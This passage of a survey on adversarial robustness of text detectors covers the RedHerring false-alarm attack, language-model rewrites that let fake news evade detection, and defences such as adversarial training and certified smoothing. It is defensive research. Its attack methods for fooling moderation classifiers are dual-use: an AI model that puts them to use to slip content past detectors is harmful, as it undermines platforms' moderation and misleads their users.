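An attacker can also try to make the tamper detector useless by causing false alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) assumes a platform where moderators review posts that the tamper detector flags. The attacker alters posts so that the tamper detector flags them while the content classifier still labels them correctly. If moderators keep finding that the classifier was right, they may stop trusting the tamper detector, and the platform may switch it off.

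RedHerring finds the word whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence most and uses BERT to generate words that fit next to it. It adds one that triggers the tamper detector without changing the classifier's label. If none does both, it adds the one that changes the tamper score most and moves on to the next most important word. In one film review, changing "feel fresh" to "feel more fresh" was enough.

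Rusert tested the attack on three tamper detectors with news stories and film reviews. Two of them were the rare-word and word-removal methods. The third, UAPAD, adds a fixed perturbation to each text and checks whether the label changes. The table gives average changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Tamper detector | Its own accuracy | Content classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | −62.3 | +7.8 |
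| Word removal | −38.7 | +3.0 |
| UAPAD | −39.0 | +7.7 |

The attack was easiest with short texts. For one classifier of short film reviews, the rare-word method wrongly flagged about 24% of the reviews before the attack and 94% after it.

Three people saw the labels from both models and then judged whether each text had been attacked. They agreed with the tamper detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts altered by PWWS and 41% of texts altered by RedHerring. This suggests RedHerring can make people doubt the detector, although it doesn't show that moderators would stop using it. The detector was also right in a sense, since an attacker had altered the RedHerring texts. To use RedHerring, an attacker must be able to see both models' confidence scores.

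The proposed defence is to ignore a tampering flag when the content classifier's confidence is very high, because ordinary attacks tend to leave it low. With a confidence cut-off of about 90%, the rare-word method's accuracy on RedHerring news stories rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, but its accuracy on stories altered by PWWS fell from 96.8% to 88.9%.

That trade looks good only if attackers stop at the decision boundary. Yin and colleagues tested longer attacks that continued until the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong label, and this defence would cancel the flags on many such texts. Retraining doesn't solve the problem either. When Rusert trained the word-removal method on RedHerring texts and attacked it again, its accuracy was still only 12% to 16%.

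### When few posts are altered

False alarms are a problem even if nobody causes them on purpose, because most posts are unaltered. Suppose a platform receives one million posts, of which 1,000 are adversarially altered. Its tamper detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | 1,000 | 900 |
| Unaltered | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

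Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, about one in 12, are correct. A moderator would have to check about 11 unaltered posts for every altered one, and a platform that deleted every flagged post would mostly delete unaltered ones.

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many attacks a tamper detector catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Most of the tests of text methods above allowed about 10%. At that rate, the platform would get 99,900 false flags, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

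Catching more of the altered posts would barely reduce the share of flags that are wrong. Even if the tamper detector caught all 1,000, about 91% of its flags would still be wrong at a 1% false-alarm rate. If it caught 90% of them, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or roughly one unaltered post in 1,100, for half its flags to be right.

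## How much does adversarial training help?

A platform can also make its content detector harder to fool through *adversarial training*. An attack program looks for changes to posts that make the detector fail, and the detector is then trained on those altered posts.

### Two loops

Mądry and colleagues popularised the usual formula in their work on images. It puts one optimisation inside another:

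minimise over θ the average of: max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ)

Here θ is the detector's parameters and y is the correct label. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the detector is. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector assigns to the correct label. This loss is 0.11 when the probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

The inner loop keeps the detector's parameters fixed and searches within the budget for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer loop then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss under that perturbation. The updated detector has different weak points, so the inner loop has to search again.

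The baking club's linear filter has weights of 3 for sales talk and −4 for baking talk, and here it flags messages that score above 0. An advert with 1 unit of sales talk and 0.25 of baking talk scores 2. With an L∞ budget of 0.30, the inner loop finds the perturbation (−0.30, 0.30), which moves the advert to (0.70, 0.55) and lowers its score to −0.1, so the filter misses it. To raise this score, the outer loop adds the altered advert's features to the weights, which become 3.70 and −3.45. The altered advert now scores 0.69, and the filter flags it.

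The new weights also affect honest posts. A member selling a used cake tin writes a post with 0.9 of sales talk and 0.8 of baking talk. The post scored −0.5 under the old weights but 0.57 under the new ones, so the filter now flags it by mistake. Training therefore usually includes unaltered posts too, and researchers report *clean accuracy*, the accuracy on unaltered posts, alongside robustness.

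Adversarial training is slow because each update includes generating an attack. An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. An attack with ten gradient steps adds about ten more of each, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The finished detector runs at its normal speed.

### Noise in the embeddings

For text, the inner loop can perturb the embeddings instead of the words. Takeru Miyato and colleagues described this method for text classifiers in 2017. It takes one gradient step of fixed L2 length in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then trains the classifier on both the original and the perturbed embeddings. This adds about one forward and one backward pass per update.

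The noise would have less effect if the network learned larger embeddings. If every embedding grew tenfold, noise of length 0.40 would matter only as much as noise of length 0.04 did before. Miyato and colleagues therefore rescale the embeddings to a standard size. FreeLB, a later method for models such as BERT, builds the noise in several smaller steps. It makes efficient use of computation by using each backward pass both to compute the next step and to contribute to the parameter update.

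This kind of training mainly protects against small changes in meaning. In the earlier baking example, the embedding of "bargain" was 0.18 away from that of "deal" and 0.58 away from that of "treat". A filter that withstands every perturbation of up to 0.40 also withstands the swap to "deal", even if nobody has listed the two words as synonyms, but it may still fail on "treat". A typo such as "barg4in" can split into different tokens with distant embeddings, and inserting a word or rewriting the sentence changes many embeddings.

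Miyato and colleagues perturbed word embeddings during training to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary text, and didn't present the method as a defence. They pointed out that a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word and that an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer.

### Training on altered texts

The alternative is to run a text attack on the training data and add the altered texts to that data. *Is BERT Really Robust?* tested this early on by adding texts that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT. TextFooler then succeeded less often against the retrained model and had to change a larger share of the words.

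Przybyła and colleagues, who organised the InCrediblAE competition, hardened their RoBERTa detector in a similar way. They first trained it for one pass through the training data. They then ran BERT-ATTACK on that data and trained the detector for one more pass on the original texts and the successful alterations.

Adversarial training on text attacks can take far more computation than training with embedding noise, because a text attack needs many queries per example. BERT-ATTACK used an average of 648 queries per news article against the ordinary BERT detector. At that rate, attacking all 60,235 training articles would take about 39 million queries. The organisers attacked only 6,000 of them to save computing power.

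Running the attack once also leaves out part of the min-max objective. The alterations fool the detector as it was before the second pass, and nobody checks which alterations fool the new version. A full adversarial loop would attack the detector again after every update.

Training on text attacks can also introduce wrong labels, because each altered text normally keeps its original label even if the attack has changed the message. For example, BERT-ATTACK changed 1986 to 1987 in the film claim. Training on the altered claim with the label "credible" would teach the detector to ignore a wrong year. Small embedding noise mostly avoids this problem.

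### Two InCrediblAE detectors

The table compares how often three attacks changed the decision of the ordinary BERT detector and of the hardened RoBERTa detector. DeepWordBug makes typos, and OpenFact is the entry that won the competition on automatic scores. In each cell, the first figure is for BERT and the second for RoBERTa:

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | DeepWordBug | OpenFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 70% → 32% | 36% → 17% | 97% → 93% |
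| Hyperpartisan news | 96% → 67% | 29% → 21% | 100% → 99% |
| COVID-19 tweets | 74% → 68% | 39% → 28% | 91% → 99% |
| Rumours | 44% → 41% | 23% → 18% | 78% → 71% |
| Fact-checking | 77% → 79% | 53% → 46% | 100% → 100% |

The hardened detector resists BERT-ATTACK much better on propaganda and news, hardly better on rumours, and no better on fact-checking. Wrong labels may partly explain the fact-checking result, since changing a single word can easily make a true claim false.

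OpenFact's performance drops little on any task and improves against RoBERTa on the COVID-19 tweets. It combines several attacks and tries another when one fails, so defending against a single attack doesn't stop it. People who checked its altered fact-checking claims found that most had lost their original meaning, so its 100% result overstates the danger on that task.

The hardened detector did make some successful attacks harder to carry out. On propaganda, the runner-up, TextTrojaners, changed the decision on 99% of sentences with BERT and 97% with the hardened RoBERTa. But its average number of queries rose from about 4,100 to 10,300, and the average semantic similarity to the original fell from 0.71 to 0.55. These success rates probably understate how much hardening would hinder an attacker who has a limited number of queries or needs to preserve the message's meaning.

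We can't credit all of the improvement to adversarial training, because the two detectors also use different base models. RoBERTa splits text into tokens differently from BERT and learned from more data. On fact-checking, the success rate of the SINAI team's attack fell from 97% to 50%, even though it replaces letters with lookalikes, which BERT-ATTACK doesn't do. BERT-ATTACK, the attack used in training, became slightly more successful on the same task. The change of model could easily explain this pattern. To separate the two effects, the organisers would have had to test a RoBERTa detector without adversarial training as well.

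### Attacks that were not in the training data

A detector trained on altered examples may learn a narrower rule than its designers want. If the baking club trains its filter on adverts with "fr3e" in them, the filter can do well by treating digits inside words as a sign of advertising, but that rule doesn't help with "f r e e" or "at no cost". The same problem occurs when an attack uses a different norm from the one used in training. The digit classifier that Maini and colleagues trained against L2 perturbations failed almost completely under an L∞ attack.

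Protection can carry over when the new attack resembles the old ones. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, tested this with a BERT classifier that sorts tweets into benign, offensive and hateful. Their attack, ToxicTrap, starts only from toxic texts that the classifier recognises and tries to get them labelled benign, so every success is an evasion. It swaps words for near-synonyms and makes small changes to characters. They trained one version of the classifier on ToxicTrap itself and another on five older attacks, then attacked each version afresh:

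| Training | ToxicTrap's success rate | Words changed per success | F1 on unaltered tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.2% | 19% | 0.730 |
| With ToxicTrap | 11.2% | 33% | 0.738 |
| With five other attacks | 6.1% | 33% | 0.685 |

All three versions use the same base model, so the improvement comes from the training. The version that had never seen ToxicTrap resisted it best, but Bespalov and colleagues suggest that ToxicTrap shares patterns with the five attacks it was trained on.

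The broader training also lowered average recall, the share of each class that the classifier identifies correctly, from 0.71 to 0.64 on unaltered tweets. If a detector misses more unaltered abuse, some authors have less reason to disguise theirs. ToxicTrap's success rate leaves out toxic tweets that the classifier already misses, so a platform has to look at both recall and the success rate.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, changed the attack in a more controlled way. They trained spam classifiers of ten sizes, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, against GCG, an attack that uses the classifier's gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of an email. In every round of training, they ran the attack on the current classifier and added 200 altered emails to a pool. The classifier then trained on a mixture of altered and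 unaltered examples. Repeating these rounds is much closer to the min-max objective than training for a single round.

Against the attack used in training, this worked well. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5%. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. Howe and colleagues then tested the spam classifiers on attacks that differed from GCG in one respect:

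| What changed | Did the protection carry over? |
|---|---|
| A weaker method chose the added tokens | Yes, at every model size |
| The tokens went in 90% of the way through the email | Mostly for large models, much less for small ones |
| The tokens went in at the start | Not effectively at any size |

Moving the added tokens from the end of an email to the beginning therefore undid most of the protection, although the test was run only once per model because it took a lot of compute. Training on random tokens gave classifiers little protection against GCG. For small models, GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%, and large models improved even less.

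These attacks add a string of odd tokens and leave the original email intact. They aren't small edits, so the results may not carry over exactly to synonym swaps or typos. The results still show that a detector can learn where an attack usually appears instead of learning to ignore it.

The study also compared how much computation attack and defence require. If the defender of a spam classifier doubles the computation for adversarial training, the attacker needs more computation to keep a 2% success rate, but less than double. Larger classifiers needed fewer training examples but more computation to reach the same robustness. They also shifted the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less computation than attack if the trend continues, though none of the models they tested had reached that point.

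### Training against changes of style

Rewriting by a language model is a harder case, especially for detectors that rely on writing style. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite fake news in the style of CNN and real news in the style of the tabloid National Enquirer. The F1 scores of 13 detectors fell by up to 38 points.

The SheepDog detector learns from three versions of every training article: the original, a rewrite in a neutral or professional tone, and a rewrite in a sensational or emotional one. Its objective adds up three losses. The first penalises wrong verdicts on the original, and the second penalises verdicts on the rewrites that differ from the verdict on the original. The third trains the detector to predict reasons for calling an article fake, such as a lack of credible sources, using labels from GPT-3.5.

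SheepDog uses RoBERTa, so an ordinary RoBERTa detector makes a fair comparison. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for two collections of political news (PolitiFact and LUN) and one of celebrity gossip (GossipCop):

| Data | Unaltered: ordinary | Unaltered: SheepDog | Rewritten: ordinary | Rewritten: SheepDog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.40 | 88.39 | 76.17 | 80.99 |
| GossipCop | 74.05 | 75.75 | 71.00 | 74.45 |
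| LUN | 82.12 | 93.04 | 52.47 | 85.63 |

SheepDog's clean performance improved on all three datasets. Wu and colleagues attribute the very large gains on LUN to its test articles coming from publishers that don't appear in the training data. A detector that has learned publishers' styles therefore does badly on LUN even without an attack. Almost all of SheepDog's robustness comes from training on rewritten articles. Without that training, its score on rewritten PolitiFact articles drops to 76.71, hardly better than ordinary RoBERTa.

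SheepDog picks its rewrites at random within each tone rather than searching for the most damaging one. GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and test rewrites, which may have made the test easier. AdStyle, a successor, also trains on articles that a language model has restyled. *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 was more useful for writing extra training examples than for judging the news directly.

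### A change of tone

*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, January 2026) tested whether training a detector to withstand changes of style also protects it against changes of sentiment. A language model rewrote fake news to be more positive and real news to be more negative, without changing the facts. On PolitiFact, RoBERTa's F1 fell from 81.33 to 59.82, while that of SheepDog, which is trained against changes of style, fell from 89.92 to 78.44. SheepDog's training therefore helped, but it still lost over 11 points.

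A neutral tone turned out to be the best disguise. The researchers rewrote the articles in three tones and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that they hadn't trained for the task. These are the shares of correctly flagged fake articles that it then passed as real:

| New tone | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4 of 22 (18%) | 26 of 267 (10%) |
| Negative | 2 of 22 (9%) | 34 of 267 (13%) |
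| Neutral | 10 of 22 (45%) | 128 of 267 (48%) |

The model seems to have learned to associate emotional language with fake news. An expert compared ten of the neutral rewrites with their originals and found no changed facts, so the rewrites that evaded detection probably kept the original message in most cases.

Tahmasebi and colleagues trained their detector, AdSent, only on neutral versions of articles. AdSent also normalises each incoming article by rewriting it in a neutral tone before classifying it. On neutral versions of PolitiFact articles, AdSent reached an F1 of 87.76, compared with 82.98 for SheepDog. On the unaltered articles, both scored about 90. AdSent uses Llama-3.1-8B, a far larger model than SheepDog's RoBERTa, so its advantage doesn't come from the training method alone.

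The F1 scores also don't show whether a detector tends to miss fake articles or flag real ones. On neutral PolitiFact articles, SheepDog caught 98% of the fake ones and AdSent 84%. SheepDog scored lower overall because it wrongly flagged 31% of the real ones, compared with 9% for AdSent. On GossipCop, SheepDog flagged 96% of fake articles and 93% of real ones, which makes it almost useless there. An evader would still have had less success against SheepDog, but a platform couldn't accept that many false alarms.

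### Choosing the worst rewrite

*MANTIS* (October 2026) brings back the inner loop. It prepares six rewrites of every training article, which vary in style (mainstream or tabloid), tone (neutral or more emotional) and framing (as public information or to encourage engagement and sharing). Each training step computes the detector's loss on all six, then updates the detector on the original and the rewrite with the highest loss. This replaces the search over a norm ball with a choice from a fixed list, so the language model only has to write each version once.

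The kind of rewrite that fools a detector varies from article to article. On GossipCop, 41 articles fooled Llama-3.1-8B only after a change of style, 42 only after a change of emotion, and 82 only after a change of framing. Training a detector on only one kind of rewrite would miss many of these weaknesses.

An experiment with a single base model, also Llama-3.1-8B, shows what the selection adds. The attack rates below are the share of correctly classified articles that the detector got wrong after at least one of three rewrites:

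| Training data | Attack rate, PolitiFact | Attack rate, GossipCop | F1, unaltered GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 11.84% | 9.13% | 77.73 |
| Originals and a random rewrite | 9.83% | 8.95% | 76.92 |
| Originals and the worst rewrite | 7.51% | 5.06% | 78.59 |

On GossipCop, training on random rewrites barely helped, while training on worst-case rewrites cut the attack rate by almost half and slightly improved clean performance. PolitiFact has only 90 test articles, so its differences amount to a few articles each. On both datasets, the attack rate counts real articles the detector came to reject as well as fake ones it came to accept.

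Other comparisons gave mixed results. On GossipCop, SheepDog had an attack rate of 8.61% and AdSent 12.87%, so AdSent's training on neutral text gave less protection against this wider mix of rewrites. On PolitiFact, AdSent did better, with 8.64% against SheepDog's 16.46%. *MANTIS* also tested its detector on SheepDog's imitations of newspapers, which the detector hadn't been trained on. It beat SheepDog on all four test sets but AdSent on only two. However, AdSent rewrites every article first, so it needed 84 times as much computing time as the *MANTIS* detector on a set of Chinese news.

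The attacker in these tests gets one attempt at each kind of rewrite and no feedback, and the test rewrites follow the same instructions as the training rewrites. An attacker who keeps rewriting until the article gets past the detector, as in EvoHarmBench, would be a much harder test.

### Updating the detector as disguises appear

Training a detector once can't prepare it for disguises invented later. In *ContiGuard* (March 2026), Kang, Miao and colleagues study a toxicity detector that learns new disguises one after another. They altered comments in nine ways, including repeated letters, lookalike characters, abbreviations and distracting text around the comment. BERT detectors trained on one disguise did well on it but poorly on most others, and no better than guessing on many.

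The simplest response is to keep training the same detector on each new disguise, but it then tends to forget the old ones. ContiGuard adds three things:

1. A language model suggests what the disguised comment means and lists signs of toxicity. The detector combines these notes with its own reading of the comment.
2. Training strengthens the features that separate toxic from harmless comments and suppresses those that push the detector towards both labels at once.
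3. The detector keeps a few examples of each old disguise and trains on them again, with a penalty if its internal representation of them drifts.

After training on all nine disguises in turn, ContiGuard classified an average of 86.5% of altered comments correctly. Plain training on one disguise after another reached 78.3%, and a detector trained on all the disguises together reached 85.9%. Removing the language model's notes lowered ContiGuard's accuracy the most, to 82.0%, while removing the stored examples lowered it to 84.7%.

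ContiGuard was 3.0% less accurate, in relative terms, on disguised comments than on ordinary ones, which implies about 89% accuracy on ordinary comments. The best of nine existing detectors also reached about 89% on those, so ContiGuard's robustness doesn't seem to reduce its accuracy on ordinary comments. The existing detectors lost between 14% and 36% of their accuracy on disguised comments, but they hadn't been trained on these disguises.

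ContiGuard can only learn a disguise after someone has noticed it and labelled examples, so a new disguise may get through until then. The main experiment used 2,584 training comments per disguise, but Kang and colleagues report that a fifth of that number still worked well and took about nine minutes of training. A platform could therefore update quickly once it has the examples.

The nine disguises also follow fixed recipes, and no attacker searched for changes that fool ContiGuard in particular. The detector did well on a separate collection of hateful comments that people had disguised, though those alterations were milder. This is useful evidence about everyday evasion, but an attacker who can query the updated detector might still find a combination of edits that it misses.

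## What can certified robustness guarantee?

Testers can only test a detector against attacks that someone has thought of, so a detector that passes every test may still fail against a new one. This has often happened to published defences. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) recount in *RS-Del* that researchers broke the defences in six of nine papers on the programme of a 2018 machine-learning conference, months before the conference took place.

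A *certificate* is a proof that no input within a distance r of x changes the detector's decision:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most r

Here f(x) is the decision, "flagged" or "not flagged". The largest r that the proof covers is the *certified radius*. The guarantee holds for every attack within this radius, even if the attacker knows the detector's parameters and has unlimited computing power. If a flagged post has a certified radius of at least ε, no perturbation within budget ε satisfies the non-detection constraint. Beyond the certified radius, an evading perturbation may or may not exist.

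The certified radius is easy to find for a linear detector. The baking advert scores 2 above the threshold, and the smallest L2 change that gets it past the filter has size 0.40, so the filter's decision is robust at every radius below 0.40.

The most direct way to certify a neural text detector is to try every possible edit. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) did this for AG-News stories in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. A story had up to 85,686 versions one character edit away, and checking them took an average of 29 seconds. With two edits there are billions of versions, and the method ran out of time. A practical certificate has to cover every version without running the detector on each one.

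### Boxes around synonyms

*Interval bound propagation* draws a box around everything the attacker could feed into the network, then calculates the lowest score that any point in the box could get. Robin Jia and colleagues used it in 2019 to certify text classifiers against synonym swaps. Each word's box contained the embeddings of that word and its allowed synonyms.

Suppose the baking filter reads two-number embeddings with weights of 3 and −4, and the advertiser may replace "bargain" with "deal" or "saving":

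| Point | Position | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| "bargain" | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "deal" | (−0.10, 0.15) | −0.9 |
| "saving" | (−0.30, −0.10) | −0.5 |
| worst corner of the box | (−0.30, 0.15) | −1.5 |

The box runs from −0.30 to 0 in the first number and from −0.10 to 0.15 in the second. The lowest score comes from taking the lower end of the range where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. The advert's score starts 2 above the threshold and stays at least 0.5 above it, so the filter flags the advert whichever synonym the advertiser picks.

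In a neural network, the same calculation gives a lower and an upper bound for every number in the first layer. These bounds form the box for the next layer, and so on up to the final score. One pass through the network can therefore cover every combination of synonyms.

The bound can be too pessimistic because the worst corner of a box usually isn't a real word. If the advert contains two words with this synonym set, the lower bound is 2 − 3 = −1, so the method can't issue a certificate. But the most damaging real choice, "deal" both times, lowers the score by only 1.8, and the filter would still flag the advert. In deep networks, this gap between the bound and the real worst case grows from layer to layer. Text classifiers also need special training before the method gives them a useful radius.

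The guarantee covers only the listed synonyms. "Treat" and "barg4in" aren't on the list, so either might get the advert past the detector. Adding every word in the vocabulary wouldn't help, because the boxes would then contain every possible text of the same length, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out. The method also needs inputs of a fixed length, so the guarantee doesn't cover inserted or deleted words.

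### Gaussian noise and its L2 radius

*Randomised smoothing* runs the detector on many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote, which avoids analysing the network layer by layer. The certificate applies to the smoothed detector defined by this vote, not to the original detector.

For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the smoothed detector's decision can't change within an L2 radius of

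R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ is the winning decision's share of the votes and p₂ is the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It turns 0.841 into 1 and 0.159 into −1.

Suppose the baking club adds noise with σ = 0.4 to both features of the advert. The weight vector (3, −4) has length 5, so the score has a standard deviation of 5 × 0.4 = 2. The advert's original score is 2 above the threshold, which is one standard deviation, so 84.1% of the noisy copies still score above it. The radius is (0.4/2) × (1 + 1) = 0.40, exactly the smallest change that evades the linear filter. For a detector with a curved boundary, the smallest change that evades it may be larger than the radius, but it can't be smaller.

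Smoothing works well for pictures. Huang and colleagues report that smoothed classifiers correctly labelled 71% of a test set from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a guarantee up to an L2 radius of about half the range of one pixel.

For text, the noise has to go into the embeddings, where L2 distance is a poor measure of inserted words. Inserting "Tonight" at the start of "The film starts at nine" is one edit, but it shifts every other word by one position, so the first position now holds "Tonight" instead of "The", the second holds "the" instead of "film", and so on. If the embedding at each of the six positions moves by 1, the L2 change is √6, or about 2.4. For the same insertion at the start of a 270-word article, it would be about 16. A radius of 0.40 is far too small to cover one inserted word.

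Text-CRS, a 2024 method, tries to solve this by jointly certifying how far the embeddings move and how far the words shift position. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many edits this covers. In a text that fills 270 positions, deleting the first word moves the other 269 words by one position each and the resulting gap by 269, for a total shift of 538. The Text-CRS certificate can cover a total shift of at most 270. It may still cover a deletion near the end, but the attacker chooses where to delete. For any text of more than two words, it therefore can't guarantee protection against even one arbitrary insertion or deletion.

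### Deleting words and taking a vote

RS-Del, which its developers tested on malware, replaces Gaussian noise with random deletion. CERT-ED applies the idea to text:

1. Delete each word of the post with probability p_del, independently of the others, and keep the rest in order.
2. Do this 1,000 times, classify each shortened copy and take the decision with the most votes.
3. Classify another 4,000 shortened copies to estimate the vote shares. Calculate a lower bound μ₁ on the winner's share and an upper bound μ₂ on the runner-up's, with 95% confidence in both together.
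4. Calculate the certified radius from μ₁, μ₂ and p_del.

The detector trains on shortened texts too, since an ordinary one copes badly with missing words.

The certificate works because random deletion often removes the attacker's changes. If an attacker replaces r words, the deletions remove all r of them in a share p_del^r of the copies. These copies match shortened copies of the original post, so the attack does not affect their votes.

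At worst, the attacker wins every other copy, a share of 1 − p_del^r. The winner's share falls by at most this amount and the runner-up's rises by at most this amount, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2(1 − p_del^r). The decision is safe if μ₁ − μ₂ is larger than that. Solving for r gives the certified radius, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down:

r = ⌊log base p_del of ½(2 + μ₂ − μ₁)⌋

With p_del = 0.9 and vote shares of 0.98 and 0.02, the expression after the logarithm is 0.52. Its base-0.9 logarithm is 6.2, so the radius is 6 words. If the attacker replaces six words, 53.1% of the copies contain none of them. The attacker can change the votes of at most the other 46.9%, which could lower the winner's share to 51.1% and raise the runner-up's to 48.9%. With seven replaced words, the attacker could control 52.2% of the copies, and the decision might change.

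Even a unanimous vote gives a logarithm of only 6.6, which still rounds down to 6. The deletion rate therefore limits the radius, however confident the detector is.

The same radius holds for insertions and deletions, even though the method never inserts anything. If the attacker adds "Tonight" to the sentence about the film, any copy that loses "Tonight" is also a possible shortened copy of the original. The proof in *RS-Del* builds on this by finding the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Each edit changes a whole word, so any misspelling of "free" counts as one edit, while writing it as "f r e e" counts as four, one replacement and three insertions.

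### Six words in an article of 270

Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED on LUN, one of the news collections used to test SheepDog. With a deletion rate of 90%, CERT-ED classified 98.28% of unaltered articles correctly, compared with 99.16% for an ordinary RoBERTa detector. The median certified radius was 6 words, and the articles average 270 words. For a typical article, the guarantee covers more than 10³⁷ altered texts, far more than any attack program could try.

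Higher deletion rates give larger radii but leave the detector less to read:

| Deletion rate | Words left, on average | Highest possible radius | Median radius | Accuracy, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 108 | 1 | 1 | 99.33% |
| 80% | 54 | 3 | 3 | 98.85% |
| 90% | 27 | 6 | 6 | 98.28% |
| 95% | 13.5 | 13 | 10 | 96.11% |
| 99% | 2.7 | 68 | 19 | 86.89% |

Surprisingly, the detector still gets 87% right when fewer than three words remain. Each word survives in about ten of the 1,000 copies, so the vote uses words from the whole article. But a copy that short is unlikely to contain a complete claim, so the detector must be picking up vocabulary or style found throughout the article rather than checking whether the article is true.

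The data may also be fairly easy, since an ordinary RoBERTa detector did much worse on LUN in the SheepDog tests, where the test articles came from unfamiliar publishers.

The method does worse on short texts and on tasks where one word can decide the answer. For AG-News stories, which average 38 words, the median radius was 2 at a deletion rate of 80%. At 99%, accuracy fell to 25%, no better than guessing among the four topics. On film reviews, a 90% deletion rate lowered accuracy from 93.47% to 88.26% and gave a median radius of only 2. Huang and colleagues suggest that single words such as "not" matter more in reviews. A one-sentence factual claim has both problems. For a ten-word claim, a 90% deletion rate would leave about 35% of the copies empty.

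The table below shows how CERT-ED did against actual attacks, on 1,000 LUN articles. It also includes RanMASK, an earlier method that hides random words behind a mask instead of deleting them. RanMASK's certificate covers only replaced words, so a single inserted word makes it void. The figures are the share of articles that each detector still classified correctly:

| Attack | Undefended | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
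|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 57.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| TextFooler | 64.6% | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| DeepWordBug | 78.5% | 90.5% | 93.3% |
| CLARE | 91.5% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| BAE, insertions only | 80.1% | 96.4% | 96.6% |

These results come from tests against five particular attacks, so they are not guarantees, and they may overstate how robust the smoothed detectors are. Each query to a smoothed detector required classifying 100 shortened copies, which slowed the attacks, and any attack that took longer than ten minutes counted as a failure. On a collection of satirical news, every CLARE attack on the smoothed detectors timed out, so the detectors' accuracy was the same with and without the attack.

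A second test avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues took LUN articles that BERT-ATTACK had already altered to fool the undefended detector and gave them to CERT-ED, which classified 94.8% of them correctly. Random deletion therefore seems to remove much of the effect of these edits. An attacker who optimises against CERT-ED itself would probably do better.

### Deleting more from longer texts

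A fixed deletion rate doesn't suit texts of very different lengths. At 90%, a 50-word post keeps only five words on average, while a 1,000-word article keeps 100 and could afford to lose more. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, raise the rate with the length of the text, |x|. With their settings, the rate is

max(p_min, 1 − k/|x|)

where k is the number of words to keep on average and p_min is a minimum rate. For LUN, they set k to 27 and p_min to 90%. A 270-word article then loses 90% of its words and a 540-word article loses 95%, so both keep about 27. A 100-word article would lose only 73% by the second expression, so the minimum of 90% applies.

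The proof is harder than for a fixed deletion rate, because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the rate. For each radius, the program therefore checks every possible mix of insertions, deletions and replacements, using bounds that depend on the lengths of the two texts.

A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. On LUN, the results were:

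| Method | Mean radius, in words | Accuracy, unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-ED, 90% deletion | 4.94 | 98.20% |
| AdaptDel, 90% minimum | 5.65 | 97.88% |
| AdaptDel+ | 10.69 | 95.09% |

AdaptDel+ more than doubles the mean radius, but much of this gain may come from deleting more words rather than from adjusting the deletion rate to each text's length. Huang and colleagues estimate that the median certificate covers about 10³⁸ texts for CERT-ED at 90% deletion and 10⁶⁷ for AdaptDel+. But in the *CERT-ED* tests, a fixed rate of 95% gave a median of about 10⁶¹, with accuracy one percentage point higher than AdaptDel+'s. AdaptDel+ also did worse than the other methods on the shortest quarter of the LUN articles.

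### A certificate from a single run

Smoothing gives a guarantee with 95% confidence because it estimates the vote shares from samples. LipsLev, by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, gives a guarantee that holds with certainty and runs the classifier only once. It calculates a *Lipschitz constant*, an upper limit on how much one character edit can change the classifier's *margin*, which is the winning class's score minus the runner-up's. The certified radius is the margin divided by this constant, rounded down. If the margin is 1 and an edit can change it by at most 0.4, the radius is 2 edits.

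LipsLev finds a network's Lipschitz constant by working out how much each layer can magnify a change and multiplying the results. In an ordinary network, the product is usually far too large to be useful, so LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's constant during training. One edit can then change the margin by at most 1.

The cost is accuracy. On AG-News, the LipsLev classifier got 74.80% of unaltered stories right, about 20 percentage points less than the ordinary RoBERTa classifier in the *CERT-ED* tests. The table shows how many stories it classified correctly with a guarantee, alongside other ways of measuring the same classifier's robustness:

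| Method | One character edit | Two character edits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy left after a strong attack | 62.20% | 46.47% |
| Trying every edit | 62.07% | too slow |
| Interval bounds | 29.10% | not possible |
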